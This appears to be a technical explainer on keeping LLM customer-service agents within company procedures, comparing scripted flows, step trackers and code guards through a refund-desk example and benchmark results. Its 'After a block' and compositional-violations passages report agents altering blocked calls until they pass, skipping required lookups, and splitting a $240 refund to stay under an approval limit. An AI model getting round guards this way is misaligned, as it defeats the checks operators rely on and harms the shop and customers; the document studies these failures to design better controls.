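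The puzzle is much simpler than a conversation. Ordinary code can solve it, and the researchers supplied a strategy that gives one right move for every position. But the refund desk can still limit each model call to one small task and the information that task requires. To classify a complaint, the model needs the customer's words and the product's name, not all ten steps of the procedure.

### Scripted steps in Agentforce

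Customer-management software company Salesforce now relies more on code to run procedures in its Agentforce platform. In an architecture guide, the company explains that the previous version left every decision to the model, so the same workflow could take different routes on different runs. Even a simple request needed at least three model calls.

The replacement, a language called Agent Script, lets a company write some instructions as code and others as prompts. Winkelmeyer (2025) described it in October as a pilot, with a public beta due in November. Salesforce dates its general release to February 2026. Scripting is optional, and in a Salesforce guide, Kharrat ranks it as the highest of six levels of control. At the lowest level, the model gets no instructions.

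Agent Script leaves more to the model than CALM does. In Salesforce's bank transfer example, code checks the accounts, the limit and the balance, and adds the transfer tool to the model's list of tools only after every check has passed. The model then decides whether to use it, whereas a CALM flow would make the transfer itself. Salesforce warns that the model may call a tool repeatedly if it stays on the list after use, so the script must remove it. Salesforce also advises against letting the model set the variable that unlocks the tool.

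Even scripted steps don't always run. Agent Script's `after_reasoning` block holds code meant to run after the model replies, but the platform skips the block if an action's output goes straight to the customer. A shop that put step 10 there could issue refunds without receipts or log entries. Salesforce recommends moving essential steps to the start of the next part of the script.

Rasa has moved in the opposite direction by adding autonomous steps, still in beta, in which a flow can hand part of a conversation to an agent until the agent has filled certain slots. At the refund desk, an agent could find the order for the bereaved relative and return the order number to the flow, which would then run its usual checks.

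## Leaving the model in charge while code keeps its place

A company can also let an agent run the whole conversation and choose its own tool calls, while a tracker stores the step the agent has reached. The agent can still handle detours, and it no longer has to work out its position from the conversation every time it replies. But unlike the model in a flow, it can ignore the next step.

### One cycle at the refund desk

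Suppose the refund agent has a tracker, and the customer with the crackling headphones has just sent a photo. The tracker's record is "step 5; order A173; 41 days old; faulty; $240; gift card". The next cycle goes like this:

1. Before the agent replies, the tracker checks whether step 5 is complete. A photo has arrived and a model that can read images finds a fault in it, so the tracker moves to step 6.
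2. The amount is above $200 and the trace contains no approval, so the tracker stops there and stores the new position.
3. It adds a line to the agent's context: "Step 6: request the manager's approval for $240. Do not issue the refund yet."
4. The agent thanks the customer, explains the wait and calls the approval tool.
5. The software adds the manager's reply to the trace, and the next cycle starts from step 6.

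If the customer asks about another parcel while waiting, the agent can look it up and answer, even though nobody has written a flow for parcels. The stored position stays at step 6. But this cycle doesn't prevent the agent from issuing the refund immediately. The tracker makes an early refund less likely, and also easier to detect, since the trace would show a refund while the stored position was still step 6.

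Code, the agent or a second model can judge whether a step is complete, and much of the difference between the designs below comes from that choice.

### Early trackers

*SOP-Agent* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2025) stores a procedure as a graph of actions joined by conditions. At each step, a program called the navigator shows the agent the actions that could come next and hides the tools for all the others. The agent's choice of tool then sets its next position in the graph. At the refund desk, a call to the photo tool would mean the agent had judged the item faulty. If two branches start with the same tool, the navigator first prompts the model to pick a branch.

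The researchers wrote 50 customer-service procedures for five industries. With the navigator, GPT-4 took exactly the right path in 99.8% of runs, compared with 67.4% for an agent given the procedure as a bulleted list. The test was easy because the tools needed no inputs and the researchers had revised the procedures by hand until GPT-4 could follow them. In a separate test with simulated household tasks, the agent sometimes ignored its directions, and tended to pick up the desk lamp when told to pick up an object and examine it under the lamp.

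Shi, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *FlowAgent*, added a way to reject wrong steps. Their procedure language lists what must come before each action. In a hospital booking, for example, the agent has to confirm that the department exists before it searches for appointments. One set of controllers warns the agent about actions it can't take yet. Another checks the action the agent chooses and makes the agent try again if a prerequisite is missing.

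Shi and colleagues object to flows because letting a customer interrupt a booking to ask about an illness would require many extra arrows in the flow chart. CALM's repair patterns can handle such interruptions, but only if a flow exists for the new request. To test their alternative, FlowAgent, they simulated customers who changed their minds, skipped ahead or avoided questions. On the company's own procedures, FlowAgent with its controllers and GPT-4o succeeded in 32% of these conversations, against 18% for the best agent with the procedure in its prompt. On two public sets of procedures, it succeeded in 10% and 7%, against 5% and 4%.

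### Compiling a procedure and showing one part at a time

A tracker usually comes with a rewritten procedure, so either could explain a better score. Yu and colleagues tested the two separately. They started from SOPBench's coded rules, which give each action a tree of conditions joined by "and" and "or". They wrote a program that compiles these trees into pseudo-code without a language model, and used the result instead of the benchmark's prose version.

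The compiled program has two layers. The upper layer has one function for each customer goal, such as applying for a credit card. The lower layer has a subroutine for each condition. Each subroutine names the tool that can verify its condition and returns true or false, with an excerpt from the tool's result as evidence. The compiler also puts any login step before the checks that depend on it.

The agent works through the program with a single bookkeeping tool. For a credit card, it first sees instructions to collect the username, assets and income, and to check that the username exists. When it calls that check, the runtime saves the agent's place in the main function on a stack and shows the agent only the check. The agent looks up the username and returns its verdict and the evidence. The runtime then stores the result, removes the check and returns the agent to the next line of the main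 function. Since a check can call another check, the stack can grow several levels deep.

The part of the program being shown is called the active frame. On the banking tasks, it averages about 570 characters, compared with about 10,000 for the full procedure.

The runtime doesn't block anything. If the agent applies for the card before checking the username, the application goes through and the log shows the violation. Yu and colleagues chose this approach because customers change their goals and evidence can arrive in several valid orders, so a strict controller might block a correct action. They recommend adding guards for irreversible actions.

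They gave six models 125 banking tasks in three versions. The table shows the percentage each model passed.

| Model | Original prose | Compiled program as text | Compiled program with tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4 | 86.4 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6 | 85.6 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81.6 | 81.6 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.2 | 86.4 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6 | 68.8 | 54.4 |
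| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8 | 75.2 | 48.8 |

Most of DeepSeek's improvement came from the rewriting, and almost all of it was on the 86 tasks that called for a refusal. Its score on those tasks rose from 68.6% with the original prose to 93.0% with the compiled text and 100% with the tracker. On the 39 tasks that called for action, the corresponding scores were 74.4%, 71.8% and 76.9%. At a refund desk, a similar result would mean fewer unjustified refunds but about as many valid requests left unfinished as before.

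The rewritten procedure can be in prose instead of code. DeepSeek passed 88.0% of the tasks when the researchers turned the compiled program back into prose. It passed 76.8% when they only added the verification instructions to the original text, so the order and grouping of the checks seem to matter too. The compiled text also cut the average number of prompt tokens per task from about 110,000 to 86,000. A company can try this kind of rewriting before it builds a tracker.

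The tracker raised that average to about 169,000 tokens, even though its frame is small. The agent needed a median of 14 model calls per task instead of 6, and each call also included the conversation and earlier tool results.

The banking result alone is weak evidence for the tracker. DeepSeek passed nine tasks only with the tracker and one only without it, and the tasks share a few templates. The researchers also left out nine tasks that no earlier run had passed. Counting those as failures lowers the three scores to 65.7%, 80.6% and 86.6%. The results across all seven of the benchmark's domains are more convincing. DeepSeek passed 58 tasks only with the tracker and 19 only without it, and for Qwen3.7-Plus the counts were 75 and 31.

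Few companies have their procedures written as machine-readable condition trees, and Yu and colleagues didn't test a compiler that starts from ordinary prose. A company would first have to write out its rules in that form, much as it would for a decision table.

### Why the tracker harmed some models

Compared with providing the same program as text, the tracker lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 26 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by 14. Scores fell most on requests the agent should have carried out. GPT-4o-mini completed 69% of these with the text and 23% with the tracker, and Qwen2.5-7B fell from 46% to 10%.

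To test whether these models needed the parts of the program that the tracker hid, Yu and colleagues put the complete program below the active frame. Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.2% on the banking tasks with the full program visible and 54.4% without it, so hiding the text wasn't the problem.

In the same control, DeepSeek passed 88.2% of 819 tasks from all seven domains with the compiled text, 91.0% with the active frame above the full program, and 92.9% with the frame alone. More than half of the gain came from making the current step prominent, and the rest came from hiding the other steps.

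The weaker models could also identify their place in the procedure. When the researchers asked four of the models about their position and progress, all scored between 91% and 99%, including the two that did worse with the tracker. But those two made more unnecessary tool calls with the tracker than without it. GPT-4o-mini often kept checking conditions after it had done what the customer wanted. Yu and colleagues conclude that these models lack "spontaneous state discipline", the habit of acting on their position without a reminder. This is more a description of the failure than an explanation. The number of extra calls also varied between reruns for the stronger models. A company should run its own test cases with and without the tracker before relying on it.

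Other trackers have helped small models. In one of the two agent designs that Balaji and colleagues tested, code checks the result of each tool call against the procedure's conditions to choose the next step. It then replaces the agent's instructions with those for that step and changes the available tools. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.44 to 0.65, above the 0.56 that GPT-4o got with the whole procedure in its prompt. GPT-4o gained nothing from the design when everything went smoothly, but its score rose from 0.51 to 0.86 when a tool failed. The researchers' company, Observe.AI, uses the design in contact centres for more than 6,000 calls a day.

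GPT-4o-mini may have done better here because it didn't have to operate the tracker. In the banking test, it had to call each check, return a verdict and cite evidence while also serving the customer. But Yu and colleagues found no significant harm when models did the same bookkeeping with the full program in view and no active frame, so the bookkeeping can't be the whole explanation. The two studies also used different tasks.

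### Releasing one step at a time

A tracker can also withhold each instruction until the agent reports that it has finished the previous one. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) tested a server that does this with four open models on 13 procedures from Amazon's SOP-Bench. The smallest model, Ministral 3 8B, called at least half of the expected tools in 95% of its runs, up from 76% when its prompt contained the whole procedure. The rates for the other three models also rose, to between 97% and 99%.

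Ministral's accuracy rose by 2.3 points, which could be chance, and the larger models' accuracy fell by 2.5 to 4.7 points. But the server removed many lucky answers. In a procedure for vetting business customers, 31% to 49% of correct answers, depending on the model, had come from runs that skipped most of the required checks. With the server, at most 8% came from such runs. An auditor might accept slightly lower accuracy in exchange for fewer lucky answers, but step-by-step delivery also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much.

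Performance dropped most on procedures with many branches. On a video-classification procedure, accuracy fell by about 22 points, averaged over the four models, when answers counted as correct only if the agent had also made the required tool calls. The server didn't use the tool results to choose a branch, and the agent couldn't look ahead to find the right one. In the refund example, an agent handling an unwanted $45 mug would still receive the instruction about a photo. A tracker for the refund procedure has to evaluate the conditions and skip the steps that don't apply.

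Step-by-step delivery also exposes badly ordered instructions. In one customer-service procedure, the rule for escalating a case came before the rule for marking it resolved, and the model stopped at the first one that seemed to fit. The log of individual steps made the mistake easy to find. Swapping the two rules reduced the server's disadvantage on that procedure from 14 points to 4.

### A second model that follows the conversation

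*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes a system in which a second model, the verifier, judges progress. The researchers first had GPT-5.4 turn each company policy in τ²-bench into a workflow graph. Each node specifies a step, such as asking the customer a question, calling a tool, choosing a branch or authorising a change, and the condition for moving on. The telecom graph has 127 nodes. A program checked the graphs for structural faults, and the researchers compared them with the policies by hand.

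The verifier runs each time the customer sends a message, before the agent replies. It reads the policy, the graph, the conversation and the stored position of every open request. From each stored position, it moves forward until it reaches a node whose condition the conversation doesn't satisfy. It then writes an instruction for the agent, and code stores the new position. A fact counts only if a tool result confirms it, but the customer's messages are enough for choices and consent. So if a customer claims to have bought the headphones three weeks ago, the verifier would instruct the agent to look up the order.

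PolicyGuide also has a weak form of blocking. After each customer message, the software intercepts the agent's first attempt to make an unauthorised change and runs the verifier again. If the agent repeats the call, the software lets it through. The researchers forced one such retry at each of 13 points in saved conversations, and all 13 calls succeeded.

With GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier, pass^4 rose from 0.19 to 0.61 on the telecom tasks and from 0.46 to 0.62 on the airline tasks. On the retail tasks it went from 0.60 to 0.61, and the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 11, so the tracker may have made no difference there.

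Differences between the policies could explain this pattern. Kang and colleagues found that 54% of the telecom rules require one action to follow the outcome of another, compared with only 5% of the airline rules and 4% of the retail rules. A telecom agent may have to ask the customer to turn off airplane mode, wait, and then test the connection. The agent itself changes nothing during those steps, so a guard has nothing to check. PolicyGuard, which checks actions, raised the telecom score only to 0.20.

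The researchers also tested the agent with the graph in its instructions but without the verifier or the stored position. The table shows pass^4 on tasks in which the agent should make a permitted change. The retail and telecom figures come from a 40-task subset of each domain, and the retail gain looks larger on that subset than on the full set.

| Domain | No guidance | Graph in the instructions | Graph with verifier and stored position |
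|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Retail | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Telecom | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.68 |

The graph alone never helped with these tasks, and in retail it made results considerably worse. A verifier without a graph wasn't enough either. On the full telecom subset, which includes tasks that call for a refusal, PolicyGuide scored 0.68, while a verifier that used the original policy text scored 0.35. FlowAgent, given the same graph as PolicyGuide, also scored 0.35.

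Because these scores don't measure the order of events, two of the researchers also wrote rules for the telecom tasks, such as diagnosing a fault before trying to fix it and testing the service afterwards. Without guidance, 17.5% of 160 runs reached the right result and followed every applicable rule, compared with 56.2% with PolicyGuide. However, 52 of the 142 guided runs that reached the right result broke at least one rule.

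The verifier adds about $0.40 to the cost of a conversation, and $0.56 in telecom. It also lengthened the average retail task from 35 seconds to 194, or roughly 20 extra seconds per verifier call. A customer using text chat might accept that delay, but one on the phone probably wouldn't. A smaller verifier would be cheaper and faster, though the researchers didn't test one.

The same graph can work with different agents. The airline graph that GPT-5.4 wrote raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass^4 from 0.48 to 0.68 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 0.72 to 0.78, with each model acting as its own verifier. A company could therefore keep its graph when it changes the agent's model.

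### Ignored instructions and wrong instructions

A tracker can fail because the agent disregards a correct instruction or because it obeys a wrong one. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) measured both kinds of failure. The agents managed purchasing projects while a simulated user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and mentioned others that were already finished. A conversation of 44 user messages counted as a success only if the agent did every required step once and did nothing it shouldn't have.

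Qwen3-235B, with reasoning turned off, succeeded in 38% of ten-step projects when it had only the conversation to work from. An accurate checklist, updated every turn, raised this to 55%. In one case the agent wrote that a step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" and then did it again. When the progress tracker instead gave direct instructions, such as that a step was done or should be carried out now, the success rate rose to 84%. Adding a gate that blocked forbidden actions raised it to 98%.

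Stronger models followed the instructions more reliably. In situations designed to tempt the agent into a mistake, Qwen3.6-35B followed 85% of them, Qwen3-235B 95% and DeepSeek V4 Pro all of them. Reasoning also reduced the need for a tracker. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 80% of the ten-step projects without help and in 88% with direct instructions. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (2026) goes further, claiming in its title that a prompt is now enough. Zhang and colleagues' results support that claim only in part, since one unaided project in five still contained a mistake.

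Wrong instructions came mainly from the matcher, the model call that decides which step a user's message refers to. The matcher was almost perfect on the standard wording, but when another model rephrased the messages, the matcher's accuracy fell to about 97.6%, or roughly one wrong match per conversation. An agent that follows direct instructions is more vulnerable to these errors. With the rephrased messages, its success rate fell from 92% to 58%, while agents with only the conversation or a checklist did about as well as before.

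At the refund desk, a customer who received a refund for the phone case last week might now write about "the other thing I sent back", meaning the headphones. If the tracker matches this to the phone case, it will report the refund to the agent as complete, and the customer will get nothing for the headphones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the system should show which step it has matched and ask the user when it can't find one.

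### Choosing between a tracker and a flow

The refund procedure suits a flow better. Most of its branches depend on typed data, so a flow can follow them without a verifier reading the whole conversation at every turn. Of the three policies in τ²-bench, the retail policy is the closest to the refund procedure, and it is the one where PolicyGuide made little difference. The owner check, photo and approval can come in almost any order as long as they all come before the refund, and a guard can check for all three when the agent tries to pay.

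A tracker makes more sense for the same shop's technical support. Suppose a customer's headphones won't connect to a phone. The agent may have to suggest a setting, wait for the customer to try it, interpret a vague report and return to an earlier test when the customer mentions a second phone. The order of the tests matters, but the conversation could take too many routes to draw. Repeating most steps or doing them early is also harmless, so a tracker may be good enough even though it can't force the agent to obey.

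An external tracker like PolicyGuide is also easier to add to a company's existing agent, because the agent keeps its tools and its way of talking to customers. The company still needs a correct graph and has to update it whenever the policy changes.

Neither design suits tasks where the right moment to act depends on noticing a hint in free text, because code has no reliable condition to test. On a benchmark of this kind, Zhang and colleagues found that showing the agent a list of its open tasks worked at least as well as telling it which one was due. If a support agent should offer a replacement when a customer sounds ready to give up, a reminder would probably work better than a step number.

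## Checking actions in code before they happen

A guard can stop an agent from issuing a refund too early, which a tracker can't do. When the agent proposes an action that would change data, the surrounding software holds the call and checks its arguments against the company's records. If the check passes, the software carries out the call. If it fails, the software returns the reason for the failure instead of a result, and the agent can try something else. The agent still runs the conversation and chooses its own steps.

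### A guard for the refund call

This guard covers most of the refund procedure:

```python
def check_refund(call, customer):
    order = orders.get(call.order_id)
    case = cases.get(call.order_id)
    total = refunds.already_paid(order) + call.amount

    if order.owner != customer:
        return block("This order belongs to another account.")
    if total > order.price:
        return block("This is more than the customer paid.")
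    if case.age_days > 30 and not case.photo_accepted:
        return block("Over 30 days old. Refuse, unless a photo shows a fault.")
    if total > 200 and not approvals.granted(order, total):
        return block("Above $200. Request the manager's approval.")
    if call.method != order.refund_method:
        return block("Refund by " + order.refund_method + ".")
    if not consents.given(order, call.amount, call.method):
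        return block("Read back the amount and method. Obtain consent.")
    return allow()
```

The agent can't write to any of the records this code reads. The approval comes from the manager's own system, and the consent comes from an "Accept" button. If the agent writes "approved by manager" when nobody has replied, the note has no effect.

Suppose the photo of the crackling headphones arrives and the agent immediately calls `issue_refund(A173, 240, store_credit)`. The customer owns the order, $240 is the price, and the accepted photo allows a refund despite the 41 days. But $240 is above the limit and the approval system has no entry, so the guard blocks the call and returns an instruction to request approval. An hour later, after the manager has agreed and the customer has accepted $240 in store credit, the agent makes the same call. Every check passes and the refund goes out.

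If a customer reports a fault in a 12-day-old item, step 5 requires a photo, but the guard doesn't enforce this because no trusted record shows that the customer reported a fault. The shop could have the guard use the model's stored classification of the complaint, but the guard would then be only as reliable as that classification.

Besides allowing or blocking a call, code can pause it. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that pauses a sensitive call until a person approves it. At step 6, the software could send the request to the manager and hold the refund until the manager replies, so the check wouldn't depend on the agent making the request.

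### Violations that produce no error

A guard is most useful when the tool it protects accepts any well-formed request. *Reason Less, Verify More* found that most failures on a set of airline tasks were silent, and tested four small guards on those tasks. The guards checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation, whether a baggage change followed the rules, whether the agent was changing the number of passengers, and whether it had read a record before editing it.

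With these guards, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. The chance of passing a task five times in a row rose from 8% to 26%. On the 26 tasks where a guard blocked something, the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change on the other 24 was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.2 also tried to make forbidden changes, and the guards raised its score from 61.2% to 71.6%. Nobody repeated the GPT-5.2 test.

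In one task, the customer lies about the booking to get a cancellation the policy forbids. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 handled it correctly in all 16 runs with the cancellation guard and in at most 1 of 16 without it. A firmer instruction to follow the rules probably wouldn't have helped, because the models were relying on false information about the booking.

The guards varied greatly in quality. All 161 calls blocked by the cancellation guard were incorrect, but 40 of the 42 calls blocked by the baggage guard were correct and should have been allowed. The paper credits the cancellation guard with nearly all of the improvement, but removing it from a set of five guards lowered success by only 2 points, which is hard to reconcile with a 12-point gain. Removing any one of the other four raised success by 3 to 6 points. The researchers wrote and tested the guards on the same tasks, so the gain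 may be smaller on new ones.

Guards did not help in the retail tasks, where the tools already reject most forbidden requests. The success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance, and a bug in one guard blocked retries that the tool would have accepted. If the shop controls the code of its refund tool, it can put the checks there, so that they apply to every program that issues refunds.

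The shop also has to decide what happens when a guard crashes. The software in this test let the call through, to avoid blocking valid requests. For a refund, holding the call and alerting staff is safer.

### Four ways to build the check

A programmer can write the refund guard in an afternoon. For longer policies, researchers have tried several ways to produce the check. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolGuard, in which a model writes guards in Python and a person can review the rules they enforce. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) describes translating the policy into logical constraints for a solver, a program that determines whether a set of constraints can all hold at once.

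*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that applies rules to a record of everything that has happened in a run. FORGE appears in other papers under its earlier name, PCAS. *PolicyGuard* shows the pending call, the policy and the conversation to a second model, which allows or blocks the call.

| Check | What it reads | What it can miss |
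|---|---|---|
| ToolGuard | The call, company records and, by design, the conversation | Rules that the generated code omits or gets wrong |
| Solver | Values that a model extracts from the call and conversation | Wrongly extracted values, and constraints looser than the policy |
| FORGE | Earlier messages, tool calls and results, and how they depend on each other | Meanings that its text-matching rules don't capture |
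| PolicyGuard | The policy, the conversation and tool results | Whatever the second model misreads or wrongly believes |

### Translating the policy

ToolGuard first matches passages of the policy to the tools they govern. A model then writes examples of permitted and forbidden requests, turns them into tests, and revises each guard until it passes or the attempts run out. The researchers checked the guards with 61 tests of their own. Guards written by GPT-4.1 passed 82% of these on average when people had matched the passages to the tools, and 75% when a model had. For the worst tool, they passed only 54%.

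These figures make human review essential, and reviewers will find omissions harder to spot than mistakes. GPT-4o found only about 77% of the passages that applied to a tool, and it did worse when the researchers added irrelevant policies to the document. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* documents a version of ToolGuard for Langflow, a program for building AI applications. Developers can read and edit the generated code there before they switch it on.

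Winston and colleagues had more trouble with the translation. When a model wrote the constraints directly, they contained syntax errors and undefined symbols. When it could repair its errors, the constraints ran but left out many rules. A model judged that a commercial tool covered about 95% of the policy, but many of the tool's rules were too loose. The final version needed manual corrections.

The loose rules came from a difference between ordinary language and logic. A clerk who reads "refunds are available within 30 days" understands that they aren't available afterwards. A literal translation doesn't include that:

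$$\text{age} \le 30 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{allowed}$$

The solver blocks a refund only if "allowed" can't be true. For an unwanted item that is 41 days old, the left side is false, so the formula holds whatever the value of "allowed". The solver sets it to true, and the refund goes out. The constraint has to work in both directions:

$$\text{allowed} \;\Leftrightarrow\; (\text{age} \le 30 \,\lor\, \text{faulty})$$

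*interwhen* (2026) adds a mathematical proof to the translation. A model writes a formal specification from the policy, then a program and a proof that the program matches the specification. In one example, the program checks where the refund for a cancelled order goes. The proof rules out coding errors, but if the specification contains the loose version of the 30-day rule, the program will enforce that version.

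PolicyGuard gives its second model the original policy along with a checklist that another model wrote. The researchers found that the airline checklist fully covered 34 of the policy's 43 requirements, partly covered 8 and omitted 1. It also allowed some customers three free bags instead of four. Having the full policy may help the second model detect such errors, but it could still miss them.

### Rules that depend on the conversation

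The agent's two refund calls for the headphones were identical, but one was premature and the other correct. A guard that checked only the call would have to treat them alike and get one wrong. *PolicyGuard* proves this and finds that 29 of the 43 requirements in the airline policy depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. Many concern consent or a question the agent has to ask.

Code can record some of these requirements directly, such as consent given through an "Accept" button. The rest require interpreting text. In Winston and colleagues' system, a model reads the conversation and fills in the values the solver needs. The solver applies its rules exactly, but if the model records "Fine, but why can't it go on my card?" as consent, the solver will treat the user as having consented when they haven't.

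In the airline test, about half of the changes the agent made without the solver were invalid, compared with 29% with it. But the agent also made fewer correct changes with the solver, and its overall success rate hardly changed. It did become more consistent: requiring it to succeed on four attempts in a row instead of one cut its success rate by 26%, compared with 40% without the solver.

FORGE records which messages and results fed into each action. Its rules are in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. A rule for the refund desk might look like this:

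```
Deny(a) :- IssuesRefund(a, order, amount), amount > 200,
           not ManagerApproved(order, amount).
```

Such rules can distinguish an approval for this refund from an approval for another. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE with a group of agents that query a drug database and need fresh approval in each session. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs. With it, they made none and still reached the right answer in all 15 runs.

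Conversation is harder for FORGE to handle. Its airline rules require the customer's confirmation before any change to a booking, but they accept a confirmation from anywhere in the relevant history, even one about a different booking. According to *PolicyGuard*, the published rules detect confirmations by searching for keywords. At the refund desk, "yes, that's my order" could then be accepted as consent to store credit.

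Even so, FORGE raised the average success rate of three models from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. GPT-5.2 gained the most on airline tasks, rising from 63.0% to 77.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's airline score fell by 1.5 points, but FORGE blocked the model's actions on only 2 of 50 tasks, so the drop was probably due to chance. A typical check took less than a millisecond.

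PolicyGuard depends most directly on the conversation. In a version without the checklist, the agent completed none of its 104 attempts at permitted changes when the second model couldn't read the dialogue, and 26% when it could. With the checklist, PolicyGuard raised pass^4 on the airline tasks from 0.46 to 0.58 for GPT-5.4, from 0.72 to 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.48 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own calls with the same checklist, its score rose only to 0.50.

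A second model can also accept a customer's false claim, as happened with the gift card whose balance was too low. Code that looked up the balance would have caught the error. At the refund desk, code can check the amounts, dates and approvals, so a second model has to check only the rules that depend on wording.

### What wrongful blocking costs

ToolGuard's own agent test used 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. Success rose from 45.0% to 68.5% with the guards. The test did not measure how many valid requests the guards would block.

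Kang and colleagues, who built both PolicyGuard and PolicyGuide, ran GPT-5.4 four times on each of the 50 airline tasks, with different checks on its actions. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Check | Change forbidden (24 tasks) | Change permitted (26 tasks) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 43.3% | 64.0% |
| ToolGuard | 96.9% | 21.2% | 57.5% |
| PolicyGuard | 100% | 44.2% | 71.0% |

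ToolGuard prevented most of the remaining failures on forbidden requests, but it halved the success rate on permitted ones. On these figures, it raises overall success only if fewer than about a third of requests are permitted. If nine in ten are permitted, as might be the case at a shop's refund desk, ToolGuard would prevent about one failure on a forbidden request for every 19 it added on permitted ones. The shop would then benefit only if a wrongful refund cost it more than 19 times as much as a mishandled valid request.

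The comparison may be unfair to ToolGuard, whose guards are designed to read the conversation. *PolicyGuard* reports that the guards it tested received no chat history, so they couldn't check consent properly. The same team also built PolicyGuard and ran the comparison. PolicyGuard's advantage still fits the other evidence, because without enough information to determine whether a condition holds, a check must either block valid calls or let bad ones through.

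Whether a guard helps also depends on the measure and the model. ToolGuard lowered GPT-5.4's success per attempt but raised its pass^4 from 0.46 to 0.52, because the agent behaved more consistently. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was already better at permitted changes, pass^4 fell from 0.72 to 0.58.

### What a guard doesn't cover

A guard runs only when the agent proposes an action that the guard covers. If the agent wrongly refuses to refund the crackling headphones, it never calls the refund tool, so the guard never runs. Zwerdling and colleagues acknowledge this limit in ToolGuard. PolicyGuard likewise doesn't check spoken promises, so an agent could tell a customer that a refund was on its way without issuing one.

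The shop can catch some of these omissions by requiring the agent to call an action that a guard can check. If the agent has to call `refuse_refund` to turn a customer away, a guard can check that the agent asked whether anything was wrong with the item. If it has to call `close_case` at the end, another guard can check that the receipt went out. The shop can also make the refund itself conditional on any step that must come before it, such as reading back the amount.

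This doesn't work as well for technical support, where an agent can make mistakes without calling any tool, such as skipping a diagnosis or forgetting to warn the customer that a reset will erase their settings. In Kang and colleagues' audit of telecom conversations, 13.1% of runs with PolicyGuard reached the right result and followed every rule about order, compared with 17.5% of runs without any check.

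Every check can also pass while the run as a whole breaks the policy. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes several forms of this, including "threshold laundering" and totals that exceed a limit. An agent could split the $240 refund into two payments of $120, each below the approval limit. The refund guard adds up earlier payments on the order, so it would block the second payment, but the first would already have gone out. If a customer returned three $150 orders on one day, no refund would need approval. The refunds manager has to decide whether that is acceptable, because the guard adds up only the payments it is programmed to include.

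### After a block

Blocking a wrong action doesn't make the agent take the right one. In one airline task from *Reason Less, Verify More*, the agent kept hitting the same guard and failed all five attempts. Other agents look for a way around the guard. With ToolGuard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had skipped a required lookup before 35.5% of the changes it made on permitted tasks, compared with 14.7% with no guard and 4.2% with PolicyGuard. *PolicyGuard* suggests that agents altered the details of a blocked call until it passed, without doing the missing step. For example, a refund agent blocked from issuing $240 might try $199.

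A guard can help an agent recover from a block by telling it what is missing. In PolicyGuard, a second model writes a short message for each block, such as one telling the agent to offer insurance and then ask for confirmation. On permitted tasks, this added about 4 turns to GPT-5.4's average conversation of 19, compared with about 6 for ToolGuard's fixed messages. FORGE also returns an explanation, and its agents completed the task in 76% of the airline runs and 82% of the retail runs in which it had blocked something. Part of the benefit of a guard may therefore come from the message rather than the block.

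The refund guard's messages already include the next step, but the code returns only the first problem it finds. An agent that tried to pay at the start could be blocked for the missing photo, then for the missing approval, and then for the missing consent. The code could prevent these repeated attempts by listing everything that is missing, in the order of the procedure. The shop also needs a limit on retries. Winston and colleagues allowed three before returning control to the user, but the shop could pass the case to staff instead.

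For tasks that an agent can plan in advance, *Soteria* (2026) checks the whole plan before any of it runs. A verifier confirms that every tool call meets its conditions, that every possible path follows the policy, and that the plan can't get stuck partway through. This could suit a batch of refunds that staff have already approved. In a live conversation, the agent can't plan that far ahead, because the next step may depend on whether the customer's headphones crackle or are the wrong colour.

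## What the division of work guarantees and what it leaves open

Tests estimate how often a system fails on the kinds of cases someone tried. When code controls the steps, the shop can also prove that certain mistakes can't happen, even in cases nobody tested. The proof for the manager's approval is short, but it depends on conditions that the shop has to maintain.

### Proving that large refunds need approval

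The CALM version of the refund procedure has four routes from the question about faults to the payment:

| Route | Complaint | Amount | Steps before `pay` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not faulty, 30 days old or less | $200 or less | `check_amount`, `ask_consent` |
| 2 | Not faulty, 30 days old or less | Over $200 | `check_amount`, `get_approval`, `ask_consent` |
| 3 | Faulty, photo accepted | $200 or less | `ask_photo`, `examine_photo`, `check_amount`, `ask_consent` |
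| 4 | Faulty, photo accepted | Over $200 | `ask_photo`, `examine_photo`, `check_amount`, `get_approval`, `ask_consent` |

Both routes for amounts over $200 go through `get_approval`, and the flow continues from there to `ask_consent` only if `approved` is true. So in every run,

$$\text{paid} \,\wedge\, \text{amount} > 200 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{approved}$$

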